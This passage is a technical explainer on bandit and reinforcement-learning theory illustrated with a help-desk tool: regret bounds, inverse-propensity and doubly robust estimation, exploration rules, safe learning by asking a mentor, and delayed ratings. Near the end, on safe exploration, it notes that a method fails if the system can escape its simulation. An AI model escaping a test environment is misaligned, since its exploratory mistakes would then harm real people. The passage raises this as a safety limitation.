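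In 2020, Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture. Their method needs on the order of S⁵K⁴/ε³ episodes, and the horizon enters only through logarithms. The method was impractical, since its running time grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues then found an efficient one. They assume that payoffs are never negative, that they add up to at most 1 in every episode, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T episodes is then at most of order

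$$\left(\sqrt{SKT} + S^2K\right) \times \text{powers of } \log(SKHT/\delta).$$

No method can guarantee regret below order √(SKT), even for a contextual bandit with S possible inputs. The many-step problem therefore has the same rate as the one-step problem once T exceeds about S³K, up to logarithmic factors.

The method estimates the transition probabilities by counting what followed each output in each state. It puts these estimates into the equation for Q and adds a bonus for outputs it has rarely tried. The bonus gives an untested output a high value until the data show otherwise. The sum in the equation passes these high values back to earlier steps, so the learner tends to move towards parts of the problem it has not explored.

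Suppose the help desk could describe every point in a chat by one of four states, such as "problem unclear" or "waiting for proof of identity". Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method of Wang and colleagues would need about 10 billion chats to find a policy within 0.1 of the best, and the method of Zhang and colleagues would need about 5,600. The conjectured lower bound would have been 20,000 chats if each had five replies and 4 million if each had 1,000, whereas the figure of 5,600 depends on the number of replies only through the logarithms.

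Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed the logarithm of H as well. Part of their argument explains why a long horizon need not mean much more to learn. Because payoffs are never negative, having more steps left can't lower the value of a state. Suppose we round the values of the four states down to multiples of 0.01 and list them for every number of remaining steps. Each value can only rise from 0 to 1 as the number of steps increases, so the list changes at most 400 times, even if an episode has a million steps. The learner's estimates have to be accurate for those few hundred lists instead of for a million. (The full proof needs a more careful form of rounding.)

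Their regret bound is of order √(SKT) + S⁸K³, up to logarithms of other quantities. This answers the theoretical question, but for the help desk's four states the second term is about 66 million, far more than the 100,000 the tool could lose at most over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues' bound is the useful one at this scale.

The assumption that transitions work the same way at every step matters. If "problem unclear" leads to different things at the second reply and at the fourth, the tool has to learn about it separately for each step. Four states over five steps then count as 20 states, and √(SKT) rises from 2,000 to about 4,500. In general, when transitions differ by step, a horizon of H steps adds a factor of √H, which Zhou and colleagues describe as unavoidable.

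### Recurring states and messages that never repeat

These results don't contradict the K<sup>H</sup> count, because they assume that the learner returns to the same states. A learner that recognises states can combine parts of different episodes. It might learn how to get proof of identity from one chat and what to do next from another, then carry out a full sequence of five replies that it has never tried before. It has to learn the payoffs and transitions for SK state-output pairs, whereas a learner that can only check whether a whole episode matches a policy has to consider K<sup>H</sup> sequences.

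A single expression covers both cases. Jia and colleagues report that in the worst case the number of episodes needed is at least of order

$$\frac{\min\{K^H,\; N,\; SK\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and that known methods nearly achieve this. They can use importance sampling, try every policy in turn, or learn about every state, and the three quantities correspond to these options. (For the last option the known guarantee has an extra factor of H.) For a help desk with 20 states, four at each of five steps, the quantities are 100,000, 1,000 and 200.

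Written messages change the third number. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* that a tool can always satisfy the Markov condition by using the whole chat so far as its input. But hardly any two chats are the same word for word, so S would be larger than the number of chats. The company has to either fall back on trying its 1,000 policies one by one or make assumptions about how different messages are related.

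In a contextual bandit, EXP4's guarantee is no weaker when inputs never repeat, because its bound does not depend on the number of inputs. Unfamiliar inputs cause trouble only when the problem also has several steps.

### Assumptions that make many steps manageable

Sorting the messages into a few states by hand works if the sorting keeps everything that matters. A more ambitious approach is to assume that a few hidden states exist and let the learner work with the raw messages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that the current message is enough to predict the future payoff of each reply, that the learner has a list of candidate prediction rules that includes the correct one, and that transitions are not random. The number of episodes their method needs then grows only polynomially with H and does not depend on the number of possible messages. They prove that the growth becomes exponential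 again if the correct rule is on the list but needs the whole history of the chat. Restricting the policies to the current message does not prevent exponential growth by itself either.

Jiang and colleagues allow random transitions. Their method, OLIVE, starts with a list of candidate rules for predicting future payoffs. It follows the rule that predicts the highest payoff and checks whether that payoff arrives. If it doesn't, OLIVE discards every rule whose predictions at successive steps are inconsistent with the new data. It takes on the order of M²H³K ln N / ε² episodes, where N is now the number of candidate rules and M is the Bellman rank, a measure of how many independent ways the rules' errors can vary. In many problems with hidden states, M is at most the number of those states.

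A polynomial guarantee can be worse than an exponential one at a short horizon. With M = 20 and K = 10, M²H³K is 500,000 at H = 5, while K<sup>H</sup> is only 100,000. OLIVE's polynomial guarantee is better from six steps on, and at ten steps it is 4 million, compared with 10 billion for K<sup>H</sup>. OLIVE also has to search through all the candidate rules, which Jiang and colleagues call its biggest drawback.

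All these methods need a list that contains a correct or nearly correct prediction rule. **Agnostic policy learning** drops this requirement and only tries to do nearly as well as the best policy in its class, as EXP4 does in a contextual bandit. In problems with several steps, Jia and colleagues show that the amount of data needed depends on how varied the policies' behaviour is. Suppose every policy sends the same clarifying question at every step, except that each offers a refund in response to one particular message at one particular step. A chat of five replies then contains at most one refund offer, so only six sequences of replies are possible. If the tool picks one of the six at random for each chat, it matches each policy in about 16,700 of the 100,000 chats, even if there are a billion policies.

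The **spanning capacity** of a policy class generalises this idea. It is the largest number of state-output pairs that the class's policies can together reach at any one step, in any problem without random transitions. For a contextual bandit, the capacity is at most K. If the learner has a simulator it can start from any state, the capacity determines how many episodes it needs, up to factors of H and ln N.

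A learner that deals with real customers has no such simulator, and a small capacity is not enough for it. The proof uses a huge collection of combination locks. Each episode begins at a randomly chosen lock, and the learner almost never sees the same one twice. A policy that opens the important locks succeeds with probability 3/4 and other behaviour succeeds with probability 1/2, so the learner can infer very little from one attempt. Because it has no simulator that would let it retry the same lock, the number of episodes it needs can grow faster than any polynomial in H.

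*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows that being able to go back is not a complete solution either. Even if the learner can return to any point it has already seen and try a different output, as a company could with simulated customers, agnostic policy learning remains intractable in general, even when the class contains the best possible policy. It is also intractable if the learner can instead start episodes from a varied set of states chosen in advance. The paper gives a method that uses both kinds of access and needs a polynomial number of episodes, provided that there are few hidden states, that each message can come from only one of them, and that the starting states cover the problem well. Its central step is to build a small model that reproduces the payoffs of all the policies in the class without modelling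 the messages.

The problem remains even when the transition probabilities have a simple form. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) considers low-rank transitions, which can be described by a small number of factors. Without further assumptions, the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with the rank.

Assumptions that are enough in a bandit problem may not be enough over several steps. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with a very large number of features, of which only a few matter. In the one-step problem it considers, it is enough that some exploratory policy would produce informative data about all the features. With more steps, the learner may be unable to find such a policy even if one exists. In the paper's example, only one of many possible first outputs leads to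 the state that provides the informative data. When there are as many features as episodes, the learner can lose at least 1/128 of the largest possible total payoff, so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, T. If the learner starts with the right exploratory policy, regret grows only as T<sup>2/3</sup>.

These lower bounds apply to the worst problems anyone can construct. Jiang and colleagues call these problems "fairly pathological" and expect most real problems to have much more structure. A real customer who received a wrong instruction would probably say so, which would reveal the stage of the lock. Still, the bounds mean that a company that succeeds with single replies can't assume the same amount of data will be enough for whole chats.

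### Treating a whole sequence as one output

A many-step problem becomes a contextual bandit if the learner commits to the whole sequence of outputs in advance. This loses nothing if the learner receives no new information during the episode, or if the first input and the outputs so far fully determine each new input, because the learner could then have planned the whole sequence at the start. A language model that writes a full response before anyone reacts to it meets the second condition, since only its own text changes as it writes.

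In a live chat, the customer supplies new information. Suppose she is equally likely to have either of two phones, and the correct instructions earn 0.9 while the wrong ones earn 0.1. A tool that reads her answer before sending instructions earns 0.9, while one that has already committed to a set of instructions earns 0.5 on average. Regret measured only against fixed scripts would not show this loss, because the best fixed script would also average 0.5.

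The other problem is the number of outputs. With K = 100,000 scripts instead of 10 replies, EXP4's regret bound for 1,000 policies rises from about 3,700 to 370,000, which is useless because the tool can't lose more than 100,000. The help desk would need 10,000 times as many chats, or a billion, to restore the old bound per customer.

That calculation assumes that knowing one script's rating doesn't help predict any other's. If each reply added a fixed amount to the rating regardless of the other four, 50 numbers (ten for each position) would be enough to calculate the ratings of all 100,000 scripts. The combination lock with hidden stages is the opposite extreme, because a script with four correct replies earns the same as a script with none.

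The company can also treat a whole policy as one output. The tool then picks one of the 1,000 policies before each chat and follows it to the end, so it can still react to the customer but chooses among 1,000 outputs instead of 100,000. The regret bound of about 37,000 for 1,000 separate levers applies to chats of any length, as long as each chat earns between 0 and 1 and doesn't affect later ones.

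## Learning a policy from the payoffs of outputs already tried

When each customer gets a single reply, the company doesn't have to try its 1,000 policies one at a time. It can even score policies that it has never used, as long as it keeps the right records. The procedure has three steps:

1. Log the input, the output, the propensity and the payoff of every round.
2. Use the log to estimate what other policies would have earned.
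3. Choose new outputs in a way that earns well and keeps the log informative.

For the customer with the new phone, the log entry would be her message, reply 3, the propensity 0.25 and the payoff 0.2. The tool has to record the propensity when it chooses the reply. Its probabilities change as it learns, so nobody can work out the propensity later from the reply alone.

### Estimating what another policy would have earned

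Suppose the company wants to know the average payoff of a new policy π. The useful records are those where the tool happened to send the reply that π would have sent, but a plain average of their payoffs can mislead. If the old tool sent π's reply to half of the easy enquiries and only a twentieth of the hard ones, the matching records contain too many easy enquiries. **Inverse propensity weighting** corrects the proportions by dividing each matching payoff by its propensity. With n records, the estimate is

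$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{[y_t = \pi(x_t)]}{p_t}\, f_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the logged propensity, $f_t$ is the logged payoff, and the square bracket is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't.

To see why this works, take one input x and average over the replies that the tool might have sent, with probabilities p(y | x):

$$\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\frac{[y = \pi(x)]}{p(y \mid x)}\, f(x, y) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

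The propensity cancels, leaving the payoff of π's own reply. In the example, an easy enquiry where the tool's reply matched π's counts twice and a hard one counts 20 times, which restores the original mix of easy and hard enquiries. The estimate is right on average as long as the tool had some chance of sending π's reply to every enquiry. EXP4 uses the same cancellation when it updates its weights.

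Suppose the tool chose uniformly among the ten replies for 1,000 enquiries. The new policy agrees with the log on 100 of them. Of those, 60 earned 1 and the other 40 earned 0. Each match counts ten times, so the estimate is 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.60.

Each of the 1,000 terms is 10 with probability 0.06 and 0 otherwise. The variance of a term is 100 × 0.06 − 0.6² = 5.64, and the standard error of the estimate is √(5.64 / 1,000), or about 0.075. With full feedback, each term would be 1 or 0, the variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the standard error would be about 0.015. Estimating from the log therefore takes more than 23 times as many enquiries to reach the same accuracy. A factor of ten arises because the log has a payoff for only a tenth of the policy's replies. The rest arises because the number of matches varies by chance, and a better estimate can remove that part.

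The company can score all 1,000 policies from the same log, but it shouldn't trust the highest score. If every policy had a true value of 0.6 and the errors in the estimates were independent, the highest of the 1,000 estimates would be about 0.85. To correct this, the company can score the chosen policy again on records it didn't use to make the choice.

Some policy classes are too large to score one policy at a time. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, instead filled in an estimated loss for every possible output in each record and trained an ordinary classifier on the completed data, which turns the problem back into supervised learning. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, point out that finding the best classifier for such data is intractable even for simple classes, so working software relies on approximations.

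### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

In the uniform log, the number of matches will typically differ from 100 by about ten. Suppose there are 110 matches and 66 of them earned a payoff of 1. The success rate among the matches is still 60 percent, but inverse propensity weighting gives 0.66.

The **self-normalised estimate** divides by the total weight of the matching records instead of by n, which here gives 660 / 1,100 = 0.60. Its standard error with 100 matches is about 0.049, so it needs only ten times as many enquiries as full feedback to be equally precise. It has a slight bias in small samples, which fades as the log grows.

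Self-normalising also stops the estimate from depending on whether the company records results as payoffs or losses. The 110 matches include 44 failures, so inverse propensity weighting gives an average loss of 0.44, which implies an average payoff of 0.56. Scoring the same records as payoffs gave 0.66. The self-normalised estimate of the average payoff is 0.60 with either scoring.

How results are coded also affects learning. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) compared methods on more than 500 datasets. They tried coding a success as a loss of −1 and a failure as 0, instead of a success as 0 and a failure as 1. For a learner that gives a fixed share of random outputs, the −1 and 0 coding was significantly better on 99 datasets and significantly worse on 27. They attribute this to the learner often failing at first, since a failure coded as 0 stays 0 however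 large its weight.

A **doubly robust estimate** also uses a payoff model, a regression that predicts the payoff of any reply to any enquiry. The company could simply average the model's predictions for the new policy's replies. That average would vary little from sample to sample, but any error in the model would go straight into it, and the model may be poor exactly where the new policy differs from the old tool. The doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and uses the matching records to correct it:

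$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\hat f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) + \frac{[y_t = \pi(x_t)]}{p_t}\,\bigl(f_t - \hat f(x_t, y_t)\bigr)\right),$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction. Take the original 100 matches and a crude model that predicts 0.5 for everything. Each of the 60 successes adds a correction of (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5, and each of the 40 failures subtracts 5. The corrections come to 100, or 0.1 per enquiry, which brings the estimate to 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.050. The crude model helps because the weight of 10 now multiplies errors of 0.5 instead of payoffs of 1.

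A better model might distinguish the half of enquiries with a 90 percent chance of success from the half with a 30 percent chance. That would lower the standard error to 0.040. It could fall to 0.015 only if the model predicted each customer's rating exactly.

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because its bias is zero if either the propensities or the model is exactly right. Suppose the true propensity is 0.1 but the log records 0.125, and the model predicts a payoff of 0.7 where the truth is 0.6. On average, inverse propensity weighting then gives 0.48, the model alone gives 0.70, and the doubly robust estimate gives 0.62. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the propensity's relative error and the model's error, here (1 − 0.1/0.125) × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.02.

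They tested the three estimates on nine public classification datasets with between 4 and 26 classes, hiding the labels and simulating a uniformly random log 500 times. The estimate from the model alone was badly biased. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate had the smaller error. In a separate test, classifiers trained on doubly robust estimates were better on all nine datasets.

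Bietti and colleagues got more mixed results on their larger collection of datasets. When the learner explored by sampling among several trained policies, doubly robust estimates had 42 more wins than losses against inverse propensity weighting. When it explored with a fixed share of random outputs, they had 63 more losses than wins. The paper's general advice to prefer doubly robust estimates fits only the first result.

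A third method, **importance-weighted regression**, beat both under either kind of exploration. It trains a payoff model, weighting each record by 1 divided by its propensity, then picks the output with the highest predicted payoff. It also needs little computation, because each new record updates the prediction for only one output.

### How a log can mislead

The company's log may have missing or wrong propensities. The company can check the recorded ones by averaging the weights (1/p for a match and 0 otherwise) over the whole log, which should give about 1 for any policy. In the uniform example, 100 matches with a weight of 10 give an average of exactly 1, and chance alone would rarely push it below 0.8 or above 1.2. Recording propensities of 0.125 instead of 0.1 would lower the average to 0.8.

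If the logged propensities are all wrong by the same factor, self-normalising cancels the error. Otherwise the company has to estimate the propensities by modelling which replies the old tool sent to which enquiries. This can fail if staff sometimes overrode the tool because of something they had heard on the phone, which the log doesn't record.

Reweighting cannot correct for outputs that the tool had no chance of giving. If login enquiries make up a fifth of the total and the old tool never sent reply 1 to any of them, a new policy that does so may earn 0.9 on each. But it has no matches there, and inverse propensity weighting counts a missing match as 0, so its estimate is 0.18 too low. If losses are scored instead of payoffs, the error is reversed, because a missing match counts as a perfect result, and a search for the best policy will favour replies that nobody has tested. Using the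 self-normalised estimate means assuming that the policy does as well on login enquiries as on the rest, while the doubly robust estimate falls back on the model's prediction. The average weight will again be about 0.8. To tell this failure from faulty propensities, the tool should log the probabilities of all ten replies, not only the one it sent.

Very small propensities cause a different problem, because they can give a few records most of the total weight. A log of 1,000 records might have 100 matches, 99 with a weight of 5 and one with a weight of 500. The average weight over all the records is 0.995, so the log passes the check above, but the rating from the customer with the weight of 500 can move the estimate by 0.5. The **effective sample size**, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 3.9 here, so the 100 matches are worth about as much as four equally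 weighted ones.

The company can cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. Dudík and colleagues show that a good payoff model limits this bias in the doubly robust estimate. It is better to avoid tiny propensities in the first place, which depends on how the tool explores.

### Four rules for choosing the next output

Suppose the tool has sent reply 3 to 99 login enquiries and estimates its payoff at 0.5. It has sent reply 1 to only three, with an estimate of 0.3, and the other eight replies are clearly worse. Four common rules handle the next login enquiry very differently.

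| Rule | Chance of sending reply 1 | Guaranteed growth of regret | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent random replies | 0.5% | T<sup>2/3</sup>, if the share suits T | Inputs come from one distribution |
| LinUCB | 100% | √T | Payoffs are linear in the features |
| Thompson sampling | 35% | Similar to upper confidence bounds | A suitable model of the payoffs |
| SquareCB | 1.7% | √T | The true payoff function is among the candidates |

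The simplest rule, **epsilon-greedy**, picks outputs at random in a fixed share of rounds. In 95 percent of rounds the tool sends the reply that looks best, and in the other 5 percent it picks one of the ten at random. Each reply that looks worse than the best therefore has a propensity of 0.005, however much worse it looks.

The T<sup>2/3</sup> rate comes from balancing two losses. Random replies to E enquiries can lose up to E in payoff, and the policy chosen from the results may be worse than the best by about √(K ln N / E) in each remaining round. Ignoring constants, the two losses are equal at about E = 8,800 for the help desk, or 9 percent of the enquiries. If the share of random replies never shrinks as T grows, regret grows in proportion to T. However, random replies make it possible to score any policy from the log. Even for a policy that never picks the best-looking reply, the estimate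 would have a standard error of about 0.035 after 100,000 rounds with a 5 percent share of random replies.

**Upper confidence bounds** direct the exploration towards replies whose payoffs are uncertain. The tool adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and sends the reply with the highest total. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB, which describes each input by a list of numerical features x and assumes that the payoff of each output is a weighted sum of them. The score of reply y is

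$$\hat\theta_y^{\top} x + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} A_y^{-1} x}, \qquad A_y = I + \sum_{s:\, y_s = y} x_s x_s^{\top}.$$

The first term is the predicted payoff, with the weights $\hat\theta_y$ fitted by regression to the past payoffs of reply y. The second term is a bonus, where α sets its strength, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the inputs that received reply y. If the features only mark the kind of enquiry, the square root is 1/√(1 + c), where c is the number of times the tool has sent this reply to that kind of enquiry. With α = 1, reply 3 scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and reply 1 scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the tool sends reply 1. If the predicted payoff of reply 1 stayed at 0.3, the tool would go back to reply 3 after sending reply 1 eight more times. Sending reply 1 to thousands of payment enquiries would not reduce its bonus for login enquiries.

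LinUCB suits problems with few features and payoffs that are close to linear. When these assumptions fail, the tool can settle on a wrong prediction and stop testing it. Foster and Rakhlin note that the regret of a version for general payoff models can then grow in proportion to T. LinUCB also chooses without randomness, so the log has a propensity of 1 for the chosen reply and 0 for the other nine.

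Under **Thompson sampling**, named after William Thompson, who wrote the 1933 article on medical trials, the tool keeps a probability distribution over payoff models. In each round it draws one model at random from the distribution and sends the reply that is best according to that model. Li and colleagues show that the square root in LinUCB's bonus can be read as a standard deviation in such a distribution. Reply 3's payoff would then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and reply 1's a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so reply 1 would have the higher payoff in about 35 percent of draws. The rule suits a company that has good prior knowledge about payoffs, and its random choices make the log more useful than LinUCB's.

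For complex models, an exact distribution is usually infeasible to compute. Bietti and colleagues use an approximation called bagging, which trains several policies. Each policy trains on every new record a random number of times, once on average, so the policies choose different replies where data are scarce. The probability of a reply is the share of policies that choose it.

**SquareCB**, Foster and Rakhlin's method, works with any regression that learns from one record at a time. The tool predicts the payoff of all ten replies and finds the best prediction. A reply whose prediction is lower by a gap g gets the probability

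$$p = \frac{1}{K + \gamma g},$$

and the best-looking reply gets whatever probability remains. For 1,000 candidate payoff models and a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula sets γ to about 239. Reply 1, with a gap of 0.2, then has a probability of 1/(10 + 47.8), or 1.7 percent. A reply with a gap of 0.5 has 0.8 percent, and no reply can fall below 0.4 percent, so the largest possible weight in the log is about 250.

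This formula limits the expected payoff lost by exploring each reply. A reply's probability times its gap is always less than 1/γ, however low its predicted payoff. By the model's own predictions, exploring nine replies therefore loses at most 9/239 = 0.038 in payoff per enquiry, or about 3,800 over the run.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, but it requires that one of the candidate models give the true average payoffs. According to Foster and Rakhlin, performance gets worse only gradually when the best candidate is slightly wrong. With the theorem's constants, the bound for the help desk is about 30,000, which is too loose to use as a forecast.

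When the best output leads the second best by a clear margin, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling have an advantage over SquareCB because their regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. But without strong assumptions about the payoff models, their regret can also be as large as the number of models. Foster and Rakhlin prove that no method can combine logarithmic growth in T with a mild dependence on the number of models in every such problem.

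### The news experiment and the large comparison

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the task of choosing which article to feature in the news panel of Yahoo's front page. For some visitors in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the featured article uniformly at random. The researchers replayed this log to each learning method. If the method chose the article the visitor had seen, it received the recorded click or non-click to learn from. Otherwise, they skipped the record. Because the log was uniformly random, the remaining records have the same distribution as live traffic. With K actions to choose from, replaying T rounds takes KT records on average, so 100,000 random help desk records would simulate about 10,000 enquiries. A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), focuses on this kind of test.

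The researchers tuned each method on one day of data, then ran it once on about 36 million records from the following week. They simulated a small stream of traffic for exploring and a larger one in which the site always showed the article that looked best. In the larger stream, a method that explored by picking random articles for a fixed share of visits, with no information about visitors, got 1.596 times as many clicks as random choice. LinUCB got 1.795 times as many, a gain of 12.5 percent over that method. But the simpler method gained 10.8 percent once it used the same visitor features as LinUCB, so most of the improvement came from using those features and little from LinUCB's more sophisticated exploration.

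Exploration mattered more in two other comparisons. In the stream used for exploring, LinUCB gained 24.2 percent over the method without features, while the random share with features lost 1.2 percent. When the methods could learn from only 1 percent of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares information between articles gained 20.1 percent in the larger stream, against 8.8 percent for the random share with the same features. A site with many articles and few visitors per article has more to gain from directed exploration. These figures come from replays, unlike Agarwal and Langford's result for the live MSN site.

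Bietti and colleagues ran a much broader test by turning labelled datasets into bandit problems. They used 525 datasets with one correct label per example, five with several correct labels, and three with graded costs. All the learners used linear models. RegCB, which *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) had earlier tested on 18 datasets, performed best. It keeps every payoff model that fits the log almost as well as the best one, then chooses the output with the highest payoff predicted by any of these models.

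The most surprising result came from a greedy learner, which always gives the output that looks best and never explores on purpose. For each other algorithm, the table shows the number of datasets on which RegCB was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse. One of these algorithms, Cover-NU, trains a set of policies to make different choices and explores only among those choices.

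| Datasets | Greedy | Cover-NU | Bagging | Fixed random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 330 held back from tuning | 7 | 26 | 49 | 68 |
| The 36 with ten or more outputs | −1 | 0 | 14 | 9 |
| The 43 with 10,000 or more examples | 3 | 17 | 14 | 36 |

Greedy learning can work because inputs vary. Different replies look best for different customers, so the tool ends up trying most of them even though it isn't designed to explore. However, Bietti and colleagues stress that it can fail badly when a problem needs deliberate exploration. Their collection may also make greedy learning look better than it is, since 404 of the 525 single-label datasets have only two possible outputs. The ranking of methods also depends on the set-up. With successes coded as 0 and failures as 1, RegCB's lead over the greedy learner grew from 7 to 64. When the researchers picked the best settings for each method on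 each dataset, Cover-NU came first, though it also had the most settings to choose from.

The methods that got the highest payoffs produced the worst logs for evaluating other policies. Bietti and colleagues used each learner's log to estimate the payoff of a policy that picks outputs at random, whose true payoff they knew. The logs from the greedy learner, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor estimates, while the log from the learner that picks at random a fixed share of the time gave good ones.

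The help desk has ten replies, and the three leading methods performed almost equally well on datasets of that kind, so it can choose among them by the quality of the logs they produce. It could also use SquareCB, which is newer than the comparison and never gives a reply zero probability. A help desk whose enquiries change over the year should be more cautious about the whole ranking, because none of the datasets changed over time.

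### When a mistake cannot be undone

Deliberate exploration is acceptable when the worst result is an unhelpful reply. But if reply 6 deletes the customer's account and all her files, the company could bar the tool from sending it. The log would then contain no evidence of how well reply 6 works for customers who do want their accounts deleted.

Regret is a poor measure of such risks. A total regret of 10 over 100,000 enquiries would be excellent by ordinary standards. But if each unit of regret meant one expected disaster, with the risk spread evenly over the run, the chance of avoiding disaster entirely would be about 0.005 percent.

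Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff of a round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Instead, it can ask a mentor, such as a member of staff, what to do with the current input. The paper assumes that advice carries over to similar inputs, so that using the mentor's answer to a nearby input lowers the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

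The first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections and makes one of two outputs safe in each, with no pattern across sections. Suppose there are 5,000 sections, L = 1, and the learner asks 500 questions in 100,000 rounds. It then has to guess in at least 4,500 sections. It guesses wrong about 45,000 times, and although each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 20,000, together they leave about an 11 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

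The second result is positive and assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It picks a policy by Hedge, the method for full feedback.
2. With a small probability it asks the mentor anyway, and uses the answer to update the weights of all policies.
3. Otherwise it looks for an earlier question to which the mentor gave the output that the policy now proposes. If it finds one about a similar input, it goes ahead. If not, it asks.

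The learner uses Hedge to keep the number of mistakes low and asks the mentor about unfamiliar inputs so that each mistake does little harm. As the number of rounds T grows, both the share of rounds in which the learner asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

The rates depend heavily on how many features describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a help desk whose inputs have one feature would ask about 15,000 questions in 100,000 rounds, with an extra risk of about 2 percent. With ten features, it would ask about 76,000 questions and the extra risk would be 58 percent, so the guarantee would be nearly useless at this scale. The method also avoids the bandit problem, because the mentor's answers are labels.

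Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether something similar could work over many steps when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for such problems. The algorithm's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than T.

For cases where no mentor is available, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw, 2025) studies a learner that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while the payoff from acting has an upper limit but no lower limit. The learner acts only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence so far does not establish harm. Liaw proves that total regret grows more slowly than T if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and similar inputs have similar payoffs. The approach requires a harmless way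 to do nothing, and slow growth in total regret does not rule out a single very harmful action.

The company can also let the tool make its worst mistakes before any customers use it. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, separates exploration from use. During exploration, dangerous outputs happen in a simulation or go only to human overseers for evaluation. But disasters may be rare. If only one enquiry in a million leads a policy to delete the wrong account, the company would need about 3 million random test enquiries for a 95 percent chance of seeing that mistake at least once.

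The proposal is to test the policies on enquiries that the learner predicts are likely to be dangerous. If one in 100 of these triggers the mistake, about 300 tests are enough. The learner then corrects for having chosen unusually risky enquiries by weighting each one according to how common it is in normal use. This applies the idea of inverse propensity weighting to inputs instead of outputs. The number of tests needed then depends on how well the learner predicts which enquiries are dangerous, rather than on how rare they are.

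The guess must give every truly dangerous enquiry, under every candidate policy, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a perfect guess would give it. According to the post, such a guess may be very hard to find. The learner must also know how often each kind of enquiry occurs in normal use, and at least one candidate policy must carry no risk. The method fails altogether if the system can escape from its simulation, because its mistakes during exploration would then be real.

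## Learning when payoffs arrive late

The methods described so far learn from each payoff before the next input arrives. If customers rate replies in a survey they return three days later, a tool that handles 1,000 enquiries a day answers 3,000 other people before it receives the rating showing that reply 3 didn't help the customer with the new phone.

A user's late rating still belongs to one known reply, so the delay only makes the tool's information old. If ratings arrive d rounds late, then in round t the tool has payoffs for rounds up to about t − d, and it has none during the first d rounds. The delay matters more when the stakes are high, because the tool may keep sending a harmful reply for three days before the first complaint arrives.

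Because d is measured in rounds, it depends on traffic. A three-day delay means d = 30 at a help desk with ten enquiries a day and d = 3 million on a website with a million visitors a day. Delay hardly matters to a company that only wants to score policies from an old log. Blanchet, Xu and Zhou (2020) point out in *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* that all the payoffs have arrived by then, except perhaps those for the last few records.

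### Keeping the records

A tool that learns while it works needs to match each late payoff to the right output:

1. When the tool sends a reply, it stores an identifier, the time, the input, the reply and the probabilities of all ten replies. The record is incomplete, because it has no payoff yet.
2. The tool goes on answering enquiries, using estimates based on the complete records.
3. When a rating arrives, the tool finds the record with the same identifier and adds the payoff and the arrival time.
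4. It updates its estimates from the completed record, using the propensity it stored in step 1.
5. It keeps track of how many records are still incomplete and how old they are.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the tool sent reply 3 with probability 0.25, but has since learned to send it to such customers only 5 percent of the time. The estimated loss should still be 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. Dividing by the current probability, 0.05, would give 16.

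Step 3 fails if the survey is anonymous. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) describes earlier work on a version of this problem in which the learner observes only the total payoff arriving in each round. Learning is still possible, but the guarantees assume that the average delay is known. Putting an identifier in the survey link is much easier.

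### The cost of a fixed delay

*Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Dudik, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) proves that delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it when every payoff arrives exactly d rounds late and the rounds are independent draws from one distribution.

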